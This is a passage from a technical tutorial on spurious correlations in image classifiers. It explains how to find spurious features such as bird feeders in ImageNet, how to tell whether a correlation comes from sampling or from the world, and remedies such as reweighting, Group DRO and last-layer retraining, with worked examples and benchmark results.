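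The most probable answer can be the wrong one to act on when some mistakes are worse than others. For the blurred landbird on water, the odds were 9 to 4 in favour of "waterbird". If mistaking a landbird for a waterbird is more than 2.25 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the model should answer "landbird" despite the odds. Similarly, pedestrians are rare on motorways, but it is dangerous for a car to discount a blurred figure for that reason.

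A model that follows the context is much harder to defend when the object is plain to see. Li and colleagues show a picture in which GPT-5 found the computer mouse in an office but missed a prominent train. A clear view of a train should outweigh the reasonable expectation that offices do not contain them. ConvNeXt-Base's mistakes with dogs that filled a quarter of the picture are probably of this kind too, though Fatima and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures.

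Reporting an absent object is usually a fault as well, even when the model is only expected to make its best guess. Most pictures of streets do not show a fire hydrant, so a model that detects no hydrant should report none, however typical the street. The exception is when the question is about what is likely to be nearby or out of view. A robot looking for a ball could sensibly start with a baseball field, and Torralba's program used context for this kind of search.

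## Finding spurious features in a dataset and telling their origin

When a classifier relies on context, some feature of that context must correlate with the class in the training data. A developer has to identify the feature and then work out why the correlation exists. Researchers have built several tools for identifying such features, but none of them can determine the correlation's origin, because that depends on how the dataset compares with the world outside it.

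### A search through all of ImageNet

In text, a developer can test every word for a correlation with the label. Images have no ready-made list of features to test, and few people would think of bird feeders if asked what might mislead a hummingbird classifier. Most methods for images therefore start with a trained model, find out which features it responds to, and ask people whether those features belong to the class.

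Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for what they call harmful spurious features. They call a feature correlated if it often appears with the class object but also appears without it. The feature is spurious if a classifier has learned it as a sign of the class, and harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the class object is absent.

They describe two types of spurious features. In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies the class to pictures that contain only the feature, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. This need not lower test accuracy, so it can go unnoticed until somebody deploys the model. A spurious shared feature appears with two classes in the training data, but more often with one of them. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as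 fireboats. A feature can be of both types. For example, classifiers also label bees on a hummingbird feeder as hummingbirds, probably because parts of the feeder look like flowers, which appear with both animals.

The search used a ResNet-50, whose second-to-last layer turns a picture $x$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x)$. To score class $k$, the network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant $b_k$. Neuhaus and colleagues keep the products separate:

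$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_j \psi_k(x)_j + b_k$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. They compute $\psi_k(x)$ for every training picture of the class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these lists vary most. Direction $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(\psi_k(x)_j - \bar{\psi}_{kj}\big), \qquad s_l = \sum_j v_{lj}$$

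to the score, where $\bar{\psi}_k$ is the class average and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Together, the contributions equal the difference between the picture's score and the average score for its class.

Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers instead of 2,048. The average for "hummingbird" is $(3, 2)$, and one picture has $(4, 4)$, which puts its score 3 above average. If the directions are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the first contributes $1.4 \times 2.2 = 3.08$ and the second $-0.2 \times 0.4 = -0.08$, so nearly all of the extra score comes from the first direction. If the pictures with the highest values along that direction all show feeders, the feeder may be a spurious feature.

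For each class, the researchers took the 128 directions with the most variation and generated a picture for each, starting with plain grey and changing the pixels, within a fixed budget, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. The grey picture contains no hummingbird, so if a feeder appears without a bird and the network still confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder is probably enough by itself. The network had to be adversarially robust, like the one in the survey behind Hard ImageNet, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise.

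A human labeller then looked at each generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of the regions responsible. The labeller marked the direction as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training pictures all showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly fell outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second labeller checked them all, leaving 322 across 233 classes. The feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%, so a feature can be harmful without appearing in most of a class's pictures.

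The method can miss a feature that is equally strong in every picture of a class, because the components describe how the pictures differ and such a feature goes into the average. The earlier survey that supplied the classes for Hard ImageNet avoided this problem because it ranked single features by their average contribution. However, its top five features for "hummingbird" responded to much the same pictures, and it missed the feeder.

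### Testing candidates on pictures without the object

A heat map or a generated picture is only indirect evidence. To test some of the candidates, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones that showed the feature but not the object. For "freight car", they found 179 such photographs that the robust network and three ordinary classifiers all labelled as freight cars.

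They then built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that a picture contained the feature and not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway. The researchers score a classifier by its AUC, which measures how well its predicted probability for the class separates these pictures from real test pictures of the class. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

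The mean AUCs for two architectures show the effect of the training data. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes.

| Architecture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

One likely reason for the improvement is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, so a model has to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Dataset size alone seems to matter less, since models trained on far larger web collections did not score higher than the fine-tuned ones.

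These scores are good for comparing models but do not show how often a model would be wrong about an ordinary feeder, because the researchers selected pictures that classifiers got wrong. The robust network scored only 0.630, but the researchers had also used it to find the features and rank the pictures, which probably lowered its score.

### Ranking pictures by their spurious cues

A developer can also sort pictures that are already in the dataset. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, took the 630 spurious pairs of class and feature from the earlier survey and used them to score each picture. If $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is how strongly picture $x$ activates feature $i$, then

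$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation within the class. Otters in water rank high and otters on land rank low, so the counterexamples collect at the bottom of the list. The score depends on the class because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Flowers, for instance, are core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies.

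The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. Averaged over the classes, all 89 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse by 10% to 30% when the cues were absent. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between their gaps across the 357 classes was 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's bias depends far more on its training data than on how it was trained.

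The conclusion is plausible, but these figures support it less strongly than they appear to. Each class's gap comes from the same 20 pictures for every model, so an unusually hard picture affects all the models. That adds to the variation between classes and makes the models look more alike. A model's average gap, by contrast, comes from thousands of pictures. Also, nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the study hardly varied the training data. The ImageNet-21k results are more direct evidence about the effect of training data.

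The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, meaning that models did better without the cues. For car wheels, accuracy was 54% lower on the pictures with the strongest cues, because a prominent car body makes a model predict some kind of car. This is the shared-feature problem again, and 63.8% of the spurious features were core for another class. Some pictures were mislabelled, so a negative gap is also a reason to check the labels.

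Developers with smaller datasets can reuse a robust network pretrained on ImageNet instead of training their own. Moayeri and colleagues took such a network, fitted only a new final layer, which takes minutes, and inspected the features with the most weight. On the waterbird benchmark, they found features that responded to the backgrounds. In a hair-colour task on CelebA, where gender is the known spurious attribute, they also found features that responded to faces and appeared to separate people by skin colour.

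### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look at individual pictures. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, here 196 of them, and can process the picture with some patches missing. Deleting a patch avoids the grey squares that can confuse a classifier. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of the correct class and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the probability without patch $k$, the influence of the patch is $z_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$. One of their two measures compares the most influential patch outside the object's bounding box with the most influential one inside:

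$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i \in B_{\text{out}}} z_i}{\max_{i \in B_{\text{in}}} z_i}$$

If deleting a patch of a watermark lowers the probability by 6 points and no patch of the object lowers it by more than 4, the result is 1.5. Any value above 1 suggests that the model relied more on something outside the box. The other measure uses averages instead of maximums.

Kang and colleagues compared three models that had the same architecture but were trained differently. On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for ordinary supervised training and 0.68 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. It was 0.35 for DINO, which learns without labels by matching the outputs of two copies of a network. The training method therefore matters too, but space bars, hockey pucks and ping-pong balls were the three worst classes for every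 model. The two studies are compatible if the data largely determine which classes are affected and the training method considerably influences how strongly they are affected.

Another weakness of the measure is that it treats everything outside the box as spurious, yet in the class "rapeseed" the box surrounds a few plants in one picture and the whole field in another. Deleting one patch at a time also probably understates large features. Removing one square of a meadow that fills half the picture leaves plenty of grass, whereas a small watermark may disappear completely. Kang and colleagues found watermarks this way, but they had no independent record of which pictures contained spurious features. In a partial check on 4,375 pictures, they added noise to the core or the non-core regions and compared the damage. For 60% to 80% of the pictures, depending on the model and the measure, the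 two methods agreed on whether the model relied mainly on non-core regions.

Scores from Grad-CAM, the popular heat-map technique that Neuhaus and colleagues' labellers also used, had little or no correlation with scores from deleting patches. One heat map is therefore not enough evidence to accept a candidate feature. Real pictures of the feature without the object are a better test.

### Searching without human judges

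Some methods avoid most of the human labour by making assumptions about shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than core features and that the dataset contains some counterexamples. One, by Yenamandra and colleagues, trains a model with heavy weight decay (a ridge penalty on its weights) to make it rely more on shortcuts, then clusters the examples to find groups that conflict with those shortcuts. If every waterbird in a dataset is on water, there is no conflicting group to find, and the method may miss the strongest shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues criticise the field for rarely stating such assumptions.

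### Comparing the dataset with the reference population

Once developers have identified a spurious feature, they can investigate its origin with four checks, which follow from the definitions of the two kinds of correlation. The most direct check is to measure the correlation again in a sample of the reference population. For a bird classifier, this sample could be a random selection of the photographs that its future users take. Someone has to label the bird and the background in each photograph.

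A convenient measure is the share of waterbirds on water minus the share of landbirds on water. When the classes are the same size and half of all pictures show water, this difference equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. The sample does not have to be large. If the true shares are 75% and 25%, a sample with 50 birds of each class estimates the difference of 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.17. With 200 of each, the margin is about 0.09.

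Comparing the dataset with a separate sample of the population is the only one of these checks that measures how much of a correlation comes from sampling. If the correlation is absent from the population, sampling or chance produced it. If it is equally strong there, a more representative sample will not weaken it. The result depends on how well the comparison sample represents the population. Photographs from a club that meets at a lake would repeat the original sampling bias. Field counts of birds avoid the photographers' preferences, but if the tool is meant for photographs, those preferences may be part of the population.

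### Comparing sources, sites and dates

Often no such sample exists, but the dataset records where and when each picture was taken. The developer can calculate the correlation within each source. If the correlation appears in the combined data but in none of the sources, pooling created it, as with the hospital markers on the X-rays. A correlation that begins on the day a new camera or search term came into use, with no change in the birds, also points to the collection process.

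Differences between sites are harder to interpret. At a lakeside reserve, for example, 90% of waterbirds and 30% of landbirds might be on water, while on farmland the figures might be 50% and 10%. The gap between the two classes is then 0.6 at the reserve and 0.4 on the farmland, and both gaps are real. If half of the reference population lives at each site, the overall gap is 0.5, but a dataset with 90% of its pictures from the reserve would have a gap of 0.58. Sampling causes the extra 0.08 because the mix of sites is wrong, even though the pictures from each site are representative of it. Dates have the same problem, since lakes freeze in winter.

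Agreement between sources does not prove that a correlation is real, because ten websites may all over-represent ducks on ponds. Steinmann and colleagues mention a more formal method, by Karlsson and Krijthe, that compares several environments to detect hidden common causes. It relies on the developer already understanding the causal mechanism well.

### Membership and empty groups

The membership test requires no new data, since the developer only considers whether a case without the feature would still belong to the class. It can reveal that a suspected spurious feature is part of the class definition, as the adjoining house is for a patio, and that the developer should perhaps treat it as core. Because it is easy to invent a plausible reason why a feature goes with a class, the developer still has to measure how common the feature is in the population before calling it typical.

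The remaining check is to count the examples in each group. An empty group means that the dataset contains no evidence for separating the class from the feature, whatever the reason. The cause may be that such cases hardly exist, that the collection process excluded them, or that the sample was too small. If a share $r$ of landbirds are on water, the chance that a random sample of $n$ landbirds contains none of them is

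$$(1 - r)^n$$

If a fraction $r$ of landbirds belongs to some group, a random sample of 100 landbirds has a $(1-r)^{100}$ chance of including none from that group. With $r = 1\%$, this chance is 37%, so an empty group would be unremarkable. With $r = 25\%$, it is less than one in a trillion, so the collection process must have kept those birds out. The developer therefore needs an estimate of $r$ from outside the dataset to interpret an empty group.

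Spuriosity rankings speed up this check because the developer can start with the lowest-ranked pictures. The developer still has to look at them, because the scores are relative to the class average and some pictures will rank lowest even if every picture in the class contains the feature.

Software can do part of this sorting when a dataset records the order of events. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) presents an algorithm for the memories of language-model agents, which are records of earlier steps that the agents reuse. The algorithm builds a causal graph from that order, then sorts correlations without a causal path into those with a recorded common cause, those with an unrecorded common cause, and those created by selection. Few image collections record what their makers rejected, so their developers have much less information for this sorting.

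### A correlation with both origins

Suppose that 75% of waterbirds and 25% of landbirds in the field are on water. In a dataset of 1,000 photographs, 500 of each class, the figures are 95% and 5%. The correlation between being a waterbird and being on water is 0.5 in the world and 0.9 in the data.

| | Expected at field rates | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 375 | 475 |
| Waterbirds on land | 125 | 25 |
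| Landbirds on water | 125 | 25 |
| Landbirds on land | 375 | 475 |

A field sample of 200 birds per class would put the real correlation between about 0.41 and 0.59, far below 0.9. By the membership test, a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, so water is typical of the class but not part of its definition. Every group has members, but two have only 25 instead of about 125, and chance cannot explain that gap because the usual random variation is only about 10.

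Comparing sources could mislead here. If half of the pictures come from a photo-sharing website, with shares of 98% and 2%, and half from a reserve's staff, with shares of 92% and 8%, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.84. Because both are very high and close to each other, a developer with no field sample might conclude that birds really are this closely tied to their habitats.

Correcting the sample would only reduce the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5. A model that used only the background would then be right 75% of the time instead of 95%, which is still much better than guessing. To remove the remaining 0.5, the developer would have to deliberately depart from the proportions found in the field.

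The share of the correlation that comes from the world depends on the measure. The correlation is 0.5 in the field and 0.9 in the dataset, which gives a share of 56%. The odds ratio is 9 in the field and 361 in the dataset, which gives a share of 37% on a logarithmic scale. It is clearer to report the two correlations, or to say that a bird on its usual background was about six times as likely to enter the dataset as a bird of the same class on the other background.

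### Reaching a decision

The table applies to a feature that correlates with the class in the dataset. "World-induced", Steinmann and colleagues' term, means that the correlation already holds in the reference population, even if the class definition does not require the feature.

| In a sample of the reference population | Would a case without the feature still belong to the class? | Conclusion |
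|---|---|---|
| No correlation | Yes | Sampling-induced, or chance if the dataset is small |
| Equally strong correlation | Yes | World-induced; a more faithful sample would not weaken it |
| Weaker correlation | Yes | Both origins; sampling accounts for the excess |
| A group that is empty in the dataset is fairly common | Yes | Sampling excluded the group, unless the dataset is too small to expect any |
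| The same group is empty or very rare | Yes | World-induced; counterexamples will be hard to find |
| Correlation of any strength | No | The feature is part of the definition and may be core |
| No sample available | Yes | Undecided; differences between sources are only a hint |

A model's behaviour cannot show whether a spurious feature comes from sampling bias or from the class definition, and the most common error is to infer the origin from it. The same 1,000 photographs could be a faithful sample of one population and a distorted sample of another. The model trained on them would be identical in both cases, so heat maps, accuracy scores and comparisons between models cannot distinguish the two. Neuhaus and colleagues found that very different classifiers make the same mistakes, and concluded that the main cause is the design of the training set rather than failures in training. That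 conclusion is reasonable, but the training set could still be representative. Koalas do live among eucalyptus trees, so even a perfect sample of koalas would teach a classifier to associate the two.

A model's accuracy can drop at a new site even if the original dataset represented its own site accurately, because the birds at the new site may have different habits. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the original sampling was bad.

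Some developers mistakenly use the dataset's own test set as the comparison sample. A test set made by randomly splitting the collection has the same distortions as the training set, so the check will nearly always make a correlation appear real. A related mistake is to choose the reference population after seeing the results, since a developer can make almost any correlation look true of the population by picking one that resembles the dataset.

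Failing to find spurious features is weak evidence that a dataset has none. Neuhaus and colleagues examined ten components per class of one network. An earlier survey examined five features per class of another network and missed the hummingbird feeder. A correlation that one model does not use is still in the data, and another model trained on the same data may use it.

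## Remedies when sampling is the cause

When a correlation is stronger in the dataset than in the reference population, the developer aims to restore the population's proportions. In the notation of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, this means moving the distorted distribution $P$ back towards $P_{\text{gt}}$. Collecting new data can do this directly, while weighting can do it only with examples already in the dataset. Methods that change the training procedure are mostly designed to achieve high accuracy in every group instead. Developers should therefore try the remedies in roughly that order, moving to the next only when they cannot meet the current one's condition.

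The cow and camel sample illustrates the drawbacks of each remedy. The curator started with 1,000 examples of each combination of animal and background, and kept 800 cows on grass, 100 cows on sand, 100 camels on grass and 800 camels on sand.

### Collecting again

The best repair is to collect a new dataset in which the background does not depend on the animal. The collector sets a quota for each of the four combinations of animal and background before anyone takes a photograph. This works only if every combination exists and collectors can reach it. In this example, the repair may take little work, because the curator threw out 900 photographs of cows on sand and 900 of camels on grass, and those files may still exist.

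Even with quotas for animal and background, the label can still correlate with something else. If one photographer supplies all the new cows on sand, the look of that camera's pictures will predict "cow". Each photographer should therefore contribute to all four combinations of animal and background. Compton and colleagues found a similar problem when they added X-rays from a second hospital.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured how much improving the proportions alone can raise accuracy. They made versions of the waterbird benchmark with 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds on their usual background, and used standard training to fit the same kind of network to each. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% at 50%, 73.8% at 95% and 38.4% at 100%.

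### Removing recording artefacts

If the spurious feature is a trace of the recording process, such as a photographer's signature, the developer can remove it and keep the examples. This works only if the developer can find every trace and separate it from the content. It doesn't work for the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, because a model could identify the hospital from most regions of an image, even without the metal token. The inverted colours in one department's files are easier to fix, because inverting them again makes the files match the rest.

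Erasing an artefact can also leave a new one. If only the waterbird pictures had a signature, a grey patch in its place would identify them just as well. The developer should crop or cover the same area in every picture. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a black area replaces a handwritten zero or one. A network may still treat the black area as a one, because ones contain fewer white pixels than zeros.

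The developer can check the cleaning by training a second classifier to predict the source of each cleaned picture. If the classifier does no better than chance, the cleaning has probably worked. If it succeeds, the developer has to find out whether the cause is a remaining artefact or a real difference between the sources, such as sicker patients at one hospital.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

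Suppose new data are out of reach but the developer knows the probability $s_i$ with which each kind of example entered the dataset. Training can then minimise

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{pop}}} \sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \frac{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)}{s_i}$$

where $N_{\text{pop}}$ is the size of the population. An example enters with probability $s_i$ and then counts $1/s_i$ times, so on average it contributes $s_i \times \ell_i / s_i = \ell_i$, the same as in the full population.

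The curator kept typical pairings with probability 0.8 and untypical ones with probability 0.1, so the weights are 1.25 and 10. The 800 cows on grass then count as 1,000, and so do the 100 cows on sand. The correlation is gone, but each cow on sand now stands for ten, and any oddity in those 100 pictures counts ten times too. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

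$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{4{,}000^2}{1{,}600 \times 1.25^2 + 200 \times 10^2} \approx 711$$

The weighted dataset contains 1,800 photographs, but its effective sample size is about 711. If the curator had kept untypical pairings with probability 0.01, the dataset would include 10 photographs of cows on sand, each with a weight of 100, and its effective sample size would be about 79.

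If a dataset has no pictures of cows on sand, reweighting cannot help, because there are no such pictures to weight. This problem is called a lack of overlap, and the only remedy is to collect pictures of cows on sand.

The developer also needs to know the selection probabilities, at least relative to one another. The developer can estimate them from a sample of the reference population, since a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the dataset. But group weights correct only for selection that depends on group. If the curator also preferred brown cows, they would still be overrepresented after weighting.

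When a large neural network fits every training example perfectly, the loss on each example is close to zero, so giving some examples more weight barely changes the total loss. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier work which found that weighting has little effect on such networks without regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits the training data.

### Exact balance and real proportions

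Many developers skip the selection probabilities and give every group the same total weight. For the cows and camels this makes no difference, because the four groups were equally common in the population. For birds whose habits really do tie them to a background, it does. Take the 1,000 photographs from the example with both origins, where the correlation was 0.5 in the field and 0.9 in the dataset:

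| Group | In the dataset | Weight that restores field proportions | Resulting count | Weight that balances the groups | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 0.79 | 375 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 5 | 125 | 10 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 5 | 125 | 10 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 0.79 | 375 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | | 543 | | 190 |

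With field proportions, a rule that uses only the background is still right 75% of the time. With balanced groups it is right half the time, so using the water doesn't improve training accuracy, even for blurred birds. Balancing therefore removes the part of the correlation that exists in the world as well as the part that comes from sampling. It also requires more data. A developer who wants the best average accuracy on the reference population should restore its proportions without balancing the groups.

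Balancing all the groups also makes the classes equally common. If only one animal in ten in the population were a cow, a model trained on balanced groups would call too many animals cows. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, use a milder condition. Where $s$ is the spurious feature and $y$ the class, they choose sampling probabilities so that

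$$P'(s = 1 \mid y = 0) = P'(s = 1 \mid y = 1)$$

This makes the feature equally common with and without the class, and the classes themselves can keep their shares.

Balancing also requires a record of which group each example belongs to, and Zhang and colleagues obtain one from image captions. Their program extracts phrases such as "a big smile", clusters those with similar meanings, and treats each cluster as a feature. It then computes the correlation between every two features. A person picks out the harmful correlations, because some, such as the one between teeth and smiles in pictures of faces, don't need fixing. On COCO, they found that 92.4% of the pictures with kites also showed people. A kite classifier was right on 97.9% of the pictures with people and 94.7% of those without.

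The correlation coefficient for kites and people was only 0.102, because this coefficient stays low when one feature is much rarer than the other. A developer who sorts candidates by it could overlook a pair in which the rarer feature almost always appears with the other. The reviewer also judges whether a correlation is harmful, not whether it came from sampling, so the method can rebalance the dataset to remove a correlation that exists in the population.

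A simpler way to balance the dataset is to discard examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. That leaves 400 of the 1,800 cows and camels, and 100 of the 1,000 birds.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sometimes the developer has group labels but no idea of the proportions in which the groups will occur. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

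$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

$n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The average loss on any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, so the method protects against every mixture.

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and raises it whenever the model has a high loss on an example from that group. Suppose four groups start at 25% each, and the model has a loss of 2 on a cow on sand. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, and rescales all four to add up to one, which leaves cows on sand with 29% of the weight. The algorithm then updates the model, scaling the update by the group's weight, and moves on to the next example.

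Group DRO does not restore the reference population. In the earlier example with blurred birds, it would tend to select the rule that uses only the bird, giving up the 5 points of average accuracy that the background can add. This protects against other mixtures of groups, but a developer who knows the population's proportions may prefer to keep the accuracy.

Group DRO also fails without strong regularisation, for the same reason as weighting. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with default settings, networks fitted nearly every training example in every group. On the CelebA hair-colour task, ERM and Group DRO then had the same worst-group accuracy on new pictures, 41.1%. When the penalty on the weights was 1,000 times as large, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. On the bird pictures, ERM fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with a much larger penalty. These drops are consistent with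 Bombari and Mondelli's result for linear regression, that a penalty can push a model towards using the background.

A network overfits small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is chosen by experiment. The term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for a group of 3,498. On the bird benchmark, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

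*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the need for group labels during training a strong assumption. The labels need not be perfect, though. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups.

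### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that ordinary training produces good features for the bird but gives too much weight to the background features. To test this, they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network trained with 95% of birds on their usual background then had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%. Even the network trained with every bird on its usual background reached 94%.

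Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a remedy called deep feature reweighting. The developer trains a network as usual on all the data, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. Fitting the new layer takes minutes and has one setting to tune. For the benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the results. The method worked much better when they fitted the layer on held-out data than when they reused the network's training data.

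The main condition for last-layer retraining is a suitable small dataset. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* describes it as data that spurious features have not affected. This is hard to achieve, since a set with balanced backgrounds may still contain some other correlation. The learned features must also contain the information the task needs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the new layer could not identify the vehicle accurately. This failure did not occur when the correlation was weaker or the objects were simpler.

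The developer whose collection has no images of cows on sand still has to find some, but perhaps only enough to fit one layer.

### The Waterbirds benchmark and its scores

Researchers have compared these remedies mostly on Waterbirds, the benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues built. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. The 4,795 training pictures have this composition:

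| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the training set, about 95% of each class is on its usual background. The validation and test sets split each class equally between the two backgrounds, which gives enough pictures to measure the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues could do this only because they made the pictures themselves. They warn that tuning would be harder with a skewed validation set, which is what most developers have.

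The original scores are now history. They come from papers of 2019 and 2022, and all the networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Reported by | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Balancing by sampling groups equally | Sagawa and colleagues | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.4% |
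| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Balancing by discarding examples | Kirichenko and colleagues | not given | 89.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The averages use the training set's proportions, so a model can score higher on them by using the water. If those proportions are wrong, ERM's higher average is not a reason to prefer it. All the remedies greatly improve the worst-group score, but their ranking is less certain. ERM's worst-group score differs by 11 points between the two papers, and the 1.5-point difference between Group DRO and last-layer retraining could be due to chance.

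Balancing does not always work. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset in which negation words are correlated with the contradiction label, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for balancing and 77.7% for Group DRO. They suspect that balancing overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) later compared more methods under a common procedure. The best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of selected pairs of pictures and reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.0%. Reweighting reached 86.7%, resampling 85.6% and Group DRO 84.8%. The simple methods now score slightly higher than Group DRO, and less than 3 points separate all four.

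In 2025, Fatima and colleagues questioned whether such gains carry over to objects of other sizes and in other positions. Their training set had, for each class, 320 pictures of large objects on their own backgrounds and 80 harder pictures. Their validation set represented every combination of size, position and background equally. They conclude that existing remedies do not improve worst-group accuracy much under these conditions. A developer who balances only class and background may therefore still have a model that fails on small cows.

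### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Bell and colleagues used published scores for 22 methods and found that the methods ranked differently on different benchmarks. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores varied about as much on Waterbirds as on NICO++, so the disagreement is not due to one benchmark having become too easy.

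They propose three conditions for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem must rank the methods similarly. To judge similarity, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log \frac{P\big(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model}\big)}{P\big(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model}\big)}$$

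$K$ is high when giving small groups more weight makes the correct labels much more probable. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which also had a $K$ of 1.32. ImageNet-9, the dataset with nine broad classes, met none of the three conditions, and MultiNLI did not meet the third.

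Bell and colleagues make a strong case that the benchmarks disagree. Their measure $K$ is easier to dispute, because it uses one remedy, reweighting, to measure the problem. A negative $K$ on MultiNLI could mean that the spurious correlation hardly matters or that reweighting does not work on that dataset. Sagawa and colleagues' MultiNLI results fit the second explanation, since balancing did harm and Group DRO gained 11 points. In defence of $K$, Bell and colleagues report almost identical results when they compute it with Group DRO.

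They advise developers to compute $K$ for their own dataset and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their test, choosing this way matched or beat both always using Group DRO and always resampling on five of eight datasets. But most of the gains were small, and on one dataset it scored 7.7 points below resampling. Its average over the eight datasets was about half a point below always resampling. More usefully, reweighting, resampling, Group DRO and CRT all had high scores that varied little between benchmarks. A developer with group labels can reasonably start with resampling, which is the simplest of these to set up.

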